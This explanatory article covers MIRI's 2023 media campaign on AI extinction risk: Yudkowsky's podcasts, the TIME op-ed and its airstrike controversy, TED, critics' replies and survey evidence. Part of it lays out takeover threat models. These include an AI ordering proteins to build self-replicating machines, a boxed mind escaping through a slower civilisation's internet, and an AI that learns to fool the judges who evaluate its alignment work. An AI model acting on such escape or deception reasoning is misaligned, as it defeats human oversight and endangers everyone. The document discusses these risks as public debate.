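# MIRI's 2023 media campaign and the communications strategy that followed

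## MIRI before 2023 and the Bankless interview

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For two decades its audience was mainly researchers. In 2023 it began telling the general public that AI smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and best-known writer, did most of the talking, and Nate Soares, its executive director until that year, did a smaller share.

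MIRI focuses on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend. Failing at this is more dangerous with more powerful systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a human can. A superintelligence would outperform any human, and humanity as a whole, at every cognitive task. MIRI's leaders believe that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that building one without that knowledge would very likely cause human extinction.

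According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, but came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built up communities of people interested in AI risks and in clear thinking, and from 2013 it concentrated on theoretical research. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy research push. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed".

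### Why MIRI said little to the public

MIRI's outreach in those years was aimed at people who might do technical work on the problem. Gretta Duleba, who joined in 2023 to manage communications, explained part of the reason in the discussion under a staff announcement by MIRI (2023). She had heard that, for a long time before she joined, the prevailing internal view was that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite other people and make them build it faster. She added that people who worried about AI expected outsiders to dismiss or misunderstand them, and did not want to frighten anyone.

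In 2023, Yudkowsky recalled an episode that fits the first worry. Elon Musk had come to a conference on the risk of AI disaster, and for a moment Yudkowsky thought that powerful people were finally paying attention. The result was OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. He considered that very nearly the worst possible response.

The case for silence weakened during 2022. On April Fools' Day, Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong, the discussion site he had started, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, and an answer near the end half pretended the whole post was one, but he meant the rest. A critical reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises the post in three claims: humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a plausible plan for alignment, the right aim is to maximise the log odds of survival, and the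 way to do that is to think in terms of dying with dignity.

Odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts the same. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is then worth about as much as moving from 33% to 50%, so a person who thinks the position nearly hopeless still has a reason to work. The critic was willing to grant the first two claims for the sake of argument, but he objected to the framing, which he found depressing and therefore unlikely to help him maximise anything.

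That same spring, a few people outside MIRI began to say openly that AI developers should stop. In a comment under the MIRI announcement, a MIRI staff member gave most of the credit to Kerry Vaughan, a commentator who "started smashing this Overton window" from April to June 2022. The Overton window is the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming absurd. By late December, MIRI had joined the calls to stop building toward AGI. The staff member said MIRI did so mostly on general principle, for lack of better ideas, and became optimistic about policy only later.

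OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly had 100 million users within two months, a figure MIRI repeated in its newsletter. According to Duleba, many at MIRI changed their minds because keeping quiet about the power of AI made little sense once so much money and attention had already arrived. Ordinary people could also now try ChatGPT themselves, which made talk of AGI sound less like science fiction.

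### The interview of 20 February 2023

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, who host the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, wanted an episode on AI because of ChatGPT. Their audience already had a link to their guest, Eliezer Yudkowsky, because a couple of large crypto donations had substantially increased MIRI's reserves in 2021. The hosts planned to end with crypto and the metaverse but dropped that part because, Adams said, it all felt pointless by then. Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) runs for an hour and 38 minutes and opens with Adams telling listeners to stay away unless they are ready for an existential crisis.

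MIRI later wrote in its newsletter that Yudkowsky had "kicked off" a new wave of public outreach in early 2023. The outreach looked much less deliberate at the time. Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that he had time for podcasts because he was on "something of a sabbatical", burned out after some twenty years of work, and he called the appearance an experiment. A saved copy of the YouTube page for Bankless (2023) shows 294,537 views but gives no date for the count and no figure for podcast-app listeners. MIRI was "positively surprised" by the reception.

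ChatGPT itself did not worry Yudkowsky, who said it was not smart enough to do anything really wrong, or really right either. He hoped, but did not predict, that language models would stall at about that level, where they would be useful for tasks that need a tool to work 80% of the time but not for those that need 99.999%. They have not stalled. In late 2026, language models working as agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yudkowsky also said the most obvious threshold for disaster was an AI that "can write the next AI". AI is moving toward that threshold, as it now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research.

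### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky started from chess. Stockfish, a chess program, plays far better than any human. Its opponent can't predict its next move, because anyone who could would play at least as well, but can predict that Stockfish will win. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would outmatch humanity in the same way at everything, so nobody can predict its methods, but we can predict that the world will end up in a state it prefers. When someone imagines that people are still alive at the end, he asks why Stockfish made a stupid move, because he thinks the superintelligence would have had to make a mistake for people to survive.

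This only works if the AI prefers a world without people in it. Yudkowsky thinks it could do so without hating anyone, because it would have some goal that doesn't involve humans and "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else". In one scenario he sketched, the AI emails instructions to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then pays someone to mix the proteins that arrive in the post. The mixture produces microscopic machines that copy themselves using air and sunlight. A few days later, everyone dies in the same second. He offered this as a lower bound on what the AI could do, since he had thought of the plan himself and something smarter could improve on it.

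Yudkowsky said that minds as kind as humans, and even kinder ones, are possible, but nobody knows how to pick one out of the enormous space of possible minds, so the builders could not give the AI a better goal. To avoid questions of moral philosophy, he used the example of asking an AI to make a second strawberry identical to the first down to the cells, without destroying the world. The task requires an AI powerful enough to invent new technology, so nobody can make it safe by keeping the AI stupid. Yudkowsky thinks people cannot yet align an AI even to this task.

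Yudkowsky's evidence was natural selection. For millions of generations it favoured only the spread of our ancestors' genes, yet it produced creatures with no concept of a gene, who wanted food, sex and much else that happened to spread genes in their surroundings. When the surroundings changed, those wants no longer reliably spread genes. Humans still want sex but use condoms, and their evolved taste for honey and fatty meat now draws them to ice cream. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers bit by bit so that it scores better on some measure. He said no law guarantees that a mind made this way will want what the measure rewards, and he expected gradient descent to do worse than evolution had.

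Researchers in other sciences get past this sort of ignorance by failing repeatedly and learning from it. In the 1950s, the founders of AI hoped that ten researchers could make real headway on language and self-improvement in two months, and it took about seventy years. Yudkowsky said people could align an AGI too if they had fifty years and unlimited retries, but that the first serious failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. He didn't expect a smaller disaster to serve as a warning, because he predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people. He thought this might happen in three years or fifteen, but could not see it taking fifty.

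Yudkowsky answered some listeners' questions in a follow-up session on Twitter. One asked why an AI could not fly off and leave Earth alone. He answered that it could if it wanted to, but that getting it to care about people a tiny bit is the same problem as getting it to care completely, just as someone has to write all of Windows 11 even for a computer that runs it only occasionally. Another listener suggested that an AI trained on human writing would absorb human values. Yudkowsky saw faint hope in this idea. He said such an AI probably would understand something about human values, but nobody knows how to find that understanding inside the AI and make its plans depend on it.

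Yudkowsky suggested almost nothing the audience could do. He said people with a real gift for finding security flaws might try alignment research, but he was not sure what MIRI would do with another $50 million. He doubted that efforts to educate the public would scale far, and he expected the episode itself to do more harm than good. His closest thing to a message was "Don't make this thing worse." He did say that with absolute power for a decade he would shut down the large computing clusters, but he saw no way to get to a worldwide ban, and he thought that anybody hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. A month later, he called on governments in TIME to adopt such a ban.

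### Pope's objections

In March, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published the most detailed response, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), which went through the episode claim by claim. He put the chance of doom at around 5%.

He thought the space of possible minds was irrelevant because the minds people can build in the near future occupy only a small part of it. Developers train them largely on human text, using methods that resemble how the brain learns. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million parameters. Results like this suggest that networks trained in similar ways turn out similar, but they are weaker evidence that the networks' goals will resemble ours.

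He thought the strawberry was a strange test. Nobody could raise a child to care only about duplicating one strawberry, he argued, and a method that could instil so narrow a goal would be unlike the only process known to produce human values. He said AI systems learn behaviour from many examples, and there are many examples of people being helpful but none of people copying strawberries cell by cell. He thought it more sensible to train an AI on broad goals and then direct it to duplicate the strawberry.

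Pope's longest discussion was about evolution. He argued that evolution acts on the genome, which mostly sets up how a brain learns and does not specify what it ends up valuing. The genome's counterpart in AI is the training code, whereas gradient descent directly changes the network's weights, which hold the learned behaviour. On this view, Stone Age and modern humans are separate training runs of the same system, and people rewarded for eating ice cream unsurprisingly come to like it. His lesson for engineers was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admitted that this is hard because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know.

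Even if Pope is right, evolution still gives Yudkowsky the one example he needs to show that selecting hard for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. But Yudkowsky also called this the obvious thing to expect from AI, and that claim requires the two processes to be alike in the respect that Pope denies. Pope later expanded his objection into a prize-winning essay. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that if understanding the mechanism behind a historical case disqualifies it as evidence about AI, most other historical comparisons would be disqualified too. The dispute continued with Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who complained that Yudkowsky and Soares still relied on vague theory, parables and analogies in the book they published that year.

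Yudkowsky himself replied briefly, remarking that the post was long and asking for its strongest point. Pope said he most wanted an answer on evolution, but he offered the passage on self-improving AI as the point he was surest of, and they discussed that. On the show Yudkowsky had said that present systems do not get smarter as they run. Pope took this as a claim about training, but Yudkowsky answered that he had meant GPT-4 does not learn from being used. Pope added the correction to his post and argued that the point still failed, because developers could let a model learn continuously and mostly choose not to. Yudkowsky also found it odd that anyone would pick apart an unscripted podcast for lay people when he had set the case out properly in writing. But the public had heard the podcast, and several readers thought this was a poor way to treat a careful critic.

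### Hanson and the question of speed

In April the hosts interviewed Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University whom Yudkowsky had named as a likely opponent. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued since the late 2000s over how the arrival of powerful AI would unfold. According to Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), Hanson expected many AIs and thought a civil war among them more likely than one AI ruling alone. He also considered regulation of AI a greater threat than AI itself, a view sharply at odds with MIRI's later demands.

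In the February interview Adams had put a version of this to Yudkowsky, asking why people could not build good AIs to fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to build a good one, and that the first very powerful AI will kill everyone before anybody finds out. That answer assumes that one AI will become very powerful clearly before the others. Yudkowsky supported it with the example of Go, where programs went from matching professionals to challenging the world champion in about a year, and where a later system, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself from scratch in days. Pope did not think one could generalise from a board game. He wrote that progress on a single narrow task often comes in jumps, while competence averaged over many tasks rises smoothly, and that Go, unlike scientific research, has fixed rules that let a computer score millions of practice games without human help.

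If Pope and Hanson are right about the speed of AI progress, no single AI gets far enough ahead to win outright, and people have some chance to learn from failures. That would remove the most alarming step in Yudkowsky's case. But it would not by itself make any AI care about people, and rivalry among AIs protects humans only if some of those AIs have a reason to keep humans alive.

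## The TIME article, the Lex Fridman interview and the TED talk

On 29 March 2023, TIME published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", in which Yudkowsky asked for a worldwide ban on building more powerful AI. Five weeks earlier, on Bankless, he had seen no way to get to such a ban. He was responding to an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

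Yudkowsky respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. AI had taken more than 60 years to get from a proposal to its present abilities. In his view, making a superintelligence safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could easily take half as long, or about 30 years, compared with the letter's six months. He also thought the letter focused on the wrong threshold. It referred to "human-competitive" AI, whereas he feared what comes after AI passes human level, and he could imagine a laboratory crossing that line without noticing.

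He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap each year because researchers keep finding ways to train more capable AI with the same computing power.

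Yudkowsky would have liked one exemption from the halt, for AI trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, though he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. In an interview the next day, he said he did not expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, even during a halt. He wanted the exemption because he hoped biologists could use such AI to find ways to make people more intelligent, and that those people would have a better chance of solving alignment.

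### Why he asked for something he did not expect

Friends had told Yudkowsky that people outside the AI industry, when they first heard about the extinction risk, tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then." He wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. He thought people who reacted so sensibly deserved to be told how bad things were, not that a six-month pause would fix it. In the next day's interview he said he had always assumed that a ban had no popular support, but that he might have been wrong. His evidence was thin, since it came from friends, and he said nobody in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they understood the problem.

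The interviewer objected that GPT-4 was not dangerous, so a call to stop now might look like crying wolf, and campaigners could save the public's attention for a GPT-6. Yudkowsky agreed that existing systems were not the danger. But he did not know what the next model would be able to do, and he expected a later halt to be harder because businesses would by then have built AI into everything. He added that a later halt would start from a more capable system, leaving less time before better training methods made it dangerous.

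The article was also far more personal than most policy proposals. Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner about her daughter losing her first tooth. He wrote that when insiders grieve at such a moment because they think the child will not grow up, the time for "political chess" has passed.

### The airstrike sentence

Most of the argument about the article concerned a few lines on enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should be willing "to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

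Within a day, critics said he had called for violence, and soon afterwards they said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He answered both charges in notes on Twitter, which are included in a later repost of the article.

His note of 30 March is about the word "violence". He argued that every law ultimately rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot those who try to escape. He credited George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit this openly. Critics were free to argue that his treaty did not justify the force it would require, and he said he had been explicit about that force so that they could. But he insisted that lawful force is different from unlawful force. For instance, he thinks many zoning laws are wrong but does not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them.

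On 31 March Yudkowsky responded to the accusation that he had called for nuclear strikes. He said he had meant that the allies should bomb a dangerous data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The nuclear risk would come from the owner's retaliation, and he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He thought it vital to announce this policy in advance, because he blamed both world wars partly on countries failing to make clear what they would fight over.

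The article's wording supports him on this point, since it does not propose using nuclear weapons. People who had read him correctly raised a more serious objection, that governments ordinarily enforce a treaty against those who signed it, and he was proposing to attack countries that had not. He conceded that this was extraordinary and cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning, cited the same case but noted that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The Osirak strike shows that a country can bomb a facility abroad without starting a full war, but it is little evidence that the same would be true in Russia or China, which do have nuclear weapons.

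Another group of readers thought the proposal followed from his premises. They reasoned that if a large training run may kill everyone, a government has at least as much reason to prevent one as to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and governments have used force for that. One critic accepted the logic but rejected the premise, putting the chance of doom below 20%. He called it insane to pursue a plan that risked nuclear war at those odds. Much of the dispute over airstrikes was therefore about how likely extinction is, and better wording could not have settled it.

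Better wording might still have prevented some of the misreadings. Later in 2023, a commenter asked what mistakes MIRI had made and suggested the airstrike line, because it was so easy to attack and mock. Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, agreed, writing, "I'm comfortable calling that a mistake." She said they had not anticipated how people would take the line and, with more foresight, would probably have made its meaning clearer. She did not withdraw the policy, but she accepted a share of the blame for the wording, as she had helped edit the draft before MIRI employed her.

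### The White House and the readers

On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News took the article to the White House press briefing. He first asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the open letter's signatories wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to a blueprint for AI rights that the administration had published the previous October. Doocy then said that an expert from MIRI expected "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good. The room laughed. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre answered that there was "a comprehensive process in place" and thanked him for the drama. The word "laughter" appears four times during the exchange in the transcript, The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). The next reporter apologised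 for moving to "a little more serious topic", an American whom Russia had detained.

Press reports of the exchange differed in how much of Yudkowsky's position they included. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* named him and explained that he wanted to go further than the letter. Directly after a passage about MIRI, Asher (2023) wrote in the Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* that Jean-Pierre had seen "the letter from the institute". The letter came from a different institute, and Yudkowsky had refused to sign it.

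The briefing reached people who would never have looked for MIRI's claim. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reported in 2024 that the article had been the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, but he gave no readership figures. He also wrote that the article and the TED talk "appear to have had a big impact", without saying on whom.

The best evidence about ordinary readers comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risk. In April 2023 it recruited 350 American adults through Prolific, a website that finds people for surveys, and showed each of seven groups of 50 a different article or video about the danger from AI. One group read Yudkowsky's article. Everyone answered the same questions before and afterwards. The Observatory published the results in *AI X-Risk in the News* and a companion piece, *Unveiling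 the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*.

| Measure | Yudkowsky's article | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who gave AI more weight among likely causes of extinction | 48% | About 30% (Fox News) to 52% (The Economist) |
| Rise in the average estimate of the extinction risk from AI | 11 points, the largest | About 4 to 9 points |
| Rise in concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
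| Rise in likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 1.5, level with CNN | 0.1 to 1.2 (apart from CNN) |

The article did at least as well as most of the milder material, which included television interviews with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus. The differences between the top few items mean little, because each group had only 50 people and the gap between 48% and 52% is two people. One of the weaker items was another TIME article, co-written by the observatory's own director, so the organisation does not seem to have arranged the test to favour its own work. Fox News' video about the White House exchange was also among the weaker items. Its viewers' concern rose by only 0.7, the smallest rise of all, although the two groups' material differed in many ways besides the laughter.

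All these figures probably overstate the article's effect on TIME's readers. People who have just read about AI killing everyone will naturally think of AI when a researcher asks what might cause extinction, and nobody checked whether they still did a month later. A commenter pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that the observatory had not weighted its sample to correct for this. The observatory replied that even small samples can detect large changes.

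The questions also did not ask about a permanent halt or airstrikes, the distinctive parts of the article. They asked about a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky had called inadequate. Across all the groups, the share who said that laboratories should pause rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories did not rose from 22% to 35%. Even after reading or watching, most participants did not give a plain yes to this weaker demand. The referendum question measured how likely people were to vote, so someone who meant to vote against a pause could score a 10.

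### Three hours with Lex Fridman

On 30 March, the day of the White House briefing, Lex Fridman, an AI researcher with a very popular interview podcast, released *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, a conversation with Yudkowsky. It lasts more than three hours, about twice as long as the Bankless interview. They spent some 43 minutes on alignment and 52 on how AGI might kill people, then moved on to consciousness, aliens, ego, mortality and love.

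In TIME, Yudkowsky had mocked OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do "our AI alignment homework" and said that merely hearing of it should make a sensible person panic. The longer Fridman interview let him explain his objection. Developers can train an AI to produce good answers only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. Anyone can check a guess at winning lottery numbers after the draw, but nobody can check a proposal for aligning a superintelligence this way, and human experts already disagree about which proposals are any good. An AI that earns approval for convincing proposals may learn only to convince, and a more capable AI will be better at finding the flaws in its judges. This argument explains why he would not wait for a smarter AI to solve alignment, though it doesn't rule out AI help on parts of the problem where people can check the work.

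Fridman and Yudkowsky often wanted different things from the conversation. Fridman likes to ask guests to "steelman" a view they reject, meaning to make the strongest case for it, and he asked Yudkowsky to make that case for releasing GPT-4's code. Yudkowsky objected to the practice itself. He thought it was worthwhile to describe an opponent's view so accurately that the opponent would accept the description, but he believed that an improved version of a view is no longer one that anyone holds.

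The longest misunderstanding was over a thought experiment. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being a fast, clever mind, shut in a box and connected to the internet of a much slower civilisation, and to work out how he would escape and change that world to suit himself. Fridman kept returning to whether he would want to harm anyone and how such a mind would go wrong in the first place, while Yudkowsky was trying to convey how helpless the slower side would be in any conflict. Both were fair questions, but they are separate steps in the argument, and an audience new to the subject could easily have lost track of which one the two men were discussing.

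Near the end of the interview, Fridman asked for advice for young people, and Yudkowsky told them not to expect a long life. In a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, one listener complained that Yudkowsky's delivery suffered "in many places" because he assumed so much prior knowledge. The same listener thought the emotional side of his speaking was already very good and wanted him to become a media figure.

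### Six minutes at TED

TED met in Vancouver in mid-April. Yudkowsky told the audience that he had suddenly learned on Friday that he needed to be there: "So, no slides, six minutes." Leberecht, one of about 1,800 attendees, described many of the others as firm optimists about technology in *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI* (2023). At a private dinner the next day, the host asked some 150 guests how they felt about AI. One person raised a hand for "only concerned", and about half did for "only excited". In the main audience, however, most people raised their hands for both excited and scared, according to Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023).

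The other speakers on AI included Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who demonstrated upcoming ChatGPT features, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Wang urged America and its allies to adopt military AI faster than their adversaries, whereas Yudkowsky had written in TIME that anyone talking of arms races was a fool.

He began by saying that he had more or less founded the field of alignment two decades earlier and considered himself to have failed. He said that nobody understands how modern AI systems work, and guessed that building something smarter than humanity would take "zero to two" more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. As on Bankless, he said that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He said he knew of no engineering plan detailed enough even to criticise.

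He then said he had no realistic plan. His "best bad take" was an international coalition that would ban large training runs, track GPU sales, monitor data centres and risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored one in a country that had not signed. He had made the same demand in TIME, but here he used softer words and did not mention an airstrike or a nuclear exchange. He said he expected that everyone would die instead, but added that "maybe humanity wakes up one morning and decides to live." He said it was not his place to decide on humanity's behalf that it would die, and not bother to warn anyone.

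Yudkowsky had only six minutes, so he left out a central step in his argument. He said that with more time he would explain why present methods won't produce a superintelligence that likes people or follows orders, then continued as if he had explained it. The host noticed the gap and asked why AIs would turn on us, since they have no envy or anger. Yudkowsky answered that training is likely to leave an AI with some want that is never satisfied, so it will always need more material and energy. He said it might then kill everyone as a side effect, or to stop people from building a rival.

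The host also said that some people in AI feared Yudkowsky could become "a very destructive figure", and asked whether he drew a line anywhere. Yudkowsky replied that stopping AI takes governments and international agreements. He said he had not proposed that individuals use violence, and that "the killer argument for that is that it would not work." This was a weaker reassurance than the one he had written at the end of March, when he explained why lawful force differs from unlawful force, because it left listeners some reason to worry that he might change his mind about what works. Yudkowsky added that all international agreements tend to rest on force. A LessWrong commenter objected that countries keep plenty of trade and climate agreements just to stay on good terms.

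### Whether he should be the public face

TED released the recording on 11 July. A local TEDx event's account had already posted a copy by mistake, and Yudkowsky's sympathisers on LessWrong argued about it at length.

The audience laughed several times and then applauded, many of them standing. Some viewers found the laughter disturbing. Others thought Yudkowsky was funny in places, as when he pulled a stupid face to show how humans compare with a superintelligence, but lacked the practice to pause for the laugh. Leberecht saw "astonished faces" and thought Yudkowsky seemed to be grieving already. He still trusted Yudkowsky more than the AI makers on the same stage, because their concern struck him as casual and they had an obvious commercial interest.

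One commenter wrote that he loved Yudkowsky and worked in the field because of him, but that Yudkowsky was not a good public speaker and should improve quickly or step aside. He feared that if Yudkowsky's manner made people want to disagree, they would look for reasons to, and that a public split over AI would be very hard to undo. Another commenter replied that the roughness helped, because Yudkowsky looked like a scientist warning of a disaster, and nobody expects such a person to be polished. A smoother speaker, he argued, might seem to have something to sell. The first commenter called this an excellent point. He conceded that the talk had not sounded condescending, though he thought Yudkowsky's other appearances had, and he still worried about how Yudkowsky came across in conversation.

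Several people also thought the talk skipped steps that a new audience needed, and one wanted to replace the exotic technology with familiar dangers such as engineered viruses and attacks on power stations. Those examples might be easier to believe, but Yudkowsky was arguing that a smarter opponent will not use the methods we can think of.

Nearly all of this came from people who already knew the arguments and were guessing how strangers would react. The critic's evidence of polarisation was that opponents of AI safety kept citing Yudkowsky with irritation, but he admitted this might only be because Yudkowsky was the loudest. The Existential Risk Observatory's survey offers some evidence against the critic, since Yudkowsky's article was the bluntest of the seven items but moved people about as much as the gentler ones. However, respondents read Yudkowsky rather than hearing him speak, and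 the average could have risen even if a minority turned hostile.

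## Other interviews, other speakers and a communications team

MIRI keeps a log of the media appearances and writings since early 2023 that it considers noteworthy. For 2023 it lists 15 outside interviews, talks and articles by Yudkowsky, all from February to July, including Bankless, TIME, Lex Fridman and TED. It also lists one podcast interview with Nate Soares, on Bankless, and one with Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, on POLITICO Tech. The log is selective, so the true totals are probably higher, but Yudkowsky clearly made most of the appearances.

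### Yudkowsky's long and short interviews

The day after TIME published his article, Yudkowsky recorded a four-hour interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Patel wrote that he had spent the time looking for reasons AI might not kill everyone, while Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong. Patel still thought doom was unlikely, and pointed impatient listeners to about 70 minutes in which the two debated his main reasons.

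Patel suggested that language models should end up with something like human psychology, because developers train them on human writing. Yudkowsky compared a model to an actor, who does not become a vampire slayer by playing one on television. He said that a model learns to play everyone on the internet and switches parts as soon as it can tell who is speaking. Patel thought a child was a better comparison, because a child whose parents tell him to be nice will usually become nice rather than pretend for twenty years. Yudkowsky answered that his parents had raised him as an Orthodox Jew and he had only learned to pretend. When Patel said that most people keep the religion they grew up with, Yudkowsky replied that surviving religions are the ones that few people leave, and that a religion brought by aliens would lose far more followers.

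Patel said that neither he nor Yudkowsky knew what was going on inside these systems, and that being wary is different from saying there is no hope. Yudkowsky granted that training on human text might make a good outcome ten times more likely, but he thought the chance would still be almost zero. In his view, very few of the things an AI might end up wanting involve living humans, so not knowing what it will want is a reason to expect the worst. Patel, like Quintin Pope before him, disputed this inference. He thought the same ignorance left room for many outcomes, some of them good.

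MIRI thought the Patel interview had some good discussion but was not the best first introduction. Stewart wrote in the newsletter that the best podcast appearance "on substance" was Yudkowsky's conversation with Logan Bartlett, a software investor at Redpoint Ventures. In its log, MIRI calls this conversation possibly the best multi-hour video introduction to AI risk and says the two men discussed the shape of the risk thoroughly and in depth.

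The list of topics in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity* helps explain the rating. Yudkowsky had time to define AI, describe how he stopped assuming that it would do the right thing automatically, and discuss the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. He reached a part called "The deadly stuff" only after 85 minutes. He and Bartlett then discussed whether people could let AI develop and fix the problems afterwards, and what the most optimistic path to survival might be. Yudkowsky also had time to explain the step he had skipped at TED, although the topic "Why would anything super intelligent pursue ending humanity?" came up after three hours, when many newcomers had probably stopped watching. MIRI was rating the content, and nobody appears to have measured whether the interview persuaded Bartlett's audience.

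Some of the shorter interviews reached people with less interest in technology. Fox News could not fit a 23-minute conversation with Yudkowsky into its weekday podcast, the Fox News Rundown, so it released the interview unedited as an extra. According to the introduction, he believed "we may need a 'shooting war'" to stop a country that refused to comply. In TIME he had only asked governments to risk such a war. On The David Pakman Show, a progressive politics programme, he spent much of the 19-minute interview on how an AI could affect the physical world. He said people would not get to decide how to use such a system, because "it is planning how to use itself."

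Yudkowsky debated the danger with the economist Russ Roberts on EconTalk, and the description in *EconTalk podcast* said listeners would hear reasons to be "very, very afraid". In July, he spent an hour with Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas. According to Hold These Truths with Dan Crenshaw (2023), they discussed global coalitions to rein in AI, China's view of the technology, and first steps Congress could take. The interview was some progress, but Crenshaw's programme described those steps as limiting AI's capacity for harm while still allowing promising research, which is much milder than a halt.

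| Outlet | Speaker | Length in MIRI's log | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Yudkowsky | 4 h 3 min | People who already follow AI |
| The Logan Bartlett Show | Yudkowsky | 3 h 13 min | Technology founders and investors |
| EconTalk | Yudkowsky | 1 h 18 min | People interested in economics |
| Bankless (July) | Soares | 1 h 12 min | Cryptocurrency enthusiasts |
| Hold These Truths | Yudkowsky | 1 h 1 min | Followers of a Republican congressman |
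| Fox News Rundown | Yudkowsky | 23 min | General public |
| The David Pakman Show | Yudkowsky | 19 min | Followers of progressive politics |
| POLITICO Tech | Bourgon | 18 min | People who follow technology policy |

Howe recalled in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that in 2023 the media wanted more interviews with MIRI's spokespeople, especially Yudkowsky, than MIRI could give.

### Soares's essays

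The log lists one podcast with Soares, Bankless' *Revolutionizing AI* (2023). His interview takes up slightly more than an hour of the episode, which lasts a little over two. The hosts asked him about MIRI, the chances of doom, the shortage of talented researchers and how he deals with pessimism, and they ended with ten minutes on "The Sliver of Utopia". The other guest, Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute, argued that people must become better aligned with each other before they can align AI. The podcast's cryptocurrency audience had heard the basic case from Yudkowsky five months before.

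Most of Soares's public work that year was writing. MIRI's log lists seven of his essays, all on MIRI's blog, and most of them need some knowledge of the field. In November he wrote about why an AI would want anything that threatens us, a question the TED host had asked Yudkowsky. Soares argued that AI's failures at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires are "two sides of the same coin". To finish a long task, an AI has to bring about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, and anything that does this reliably behaves as though it wants the outcome. He therefore expected AI to behave more as if it had desires as it got better at long tasks.

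In October, before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Soares and his colleague Matthew Gray reviewed the safety policies that seven organisations had submitted. They also reviewed the government's requests and found some glaring omissions in them. Soares ranked Anthropic first, a little ahead of OpenAI. DeepMind was well behind them and slightly ahead of Microsoft. Amazon was much further back, and Meta was behind Amazon. A high rank did not mean that MIRI considered a policy good enough. Two months later, Bourgon cited Anthropic's policy to the Senate as an example of a voluntary commitment and said that such commitments were too new to prevent a catastrophe.

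In another October essay, Soares wrote that most research on directing AI probably also makes AI more powerful. He thought it is prohibitively hard to build a bureaucracy that can tell real solutions from fake ones until there is a mature science of AI.

### Bourgon at the Senate

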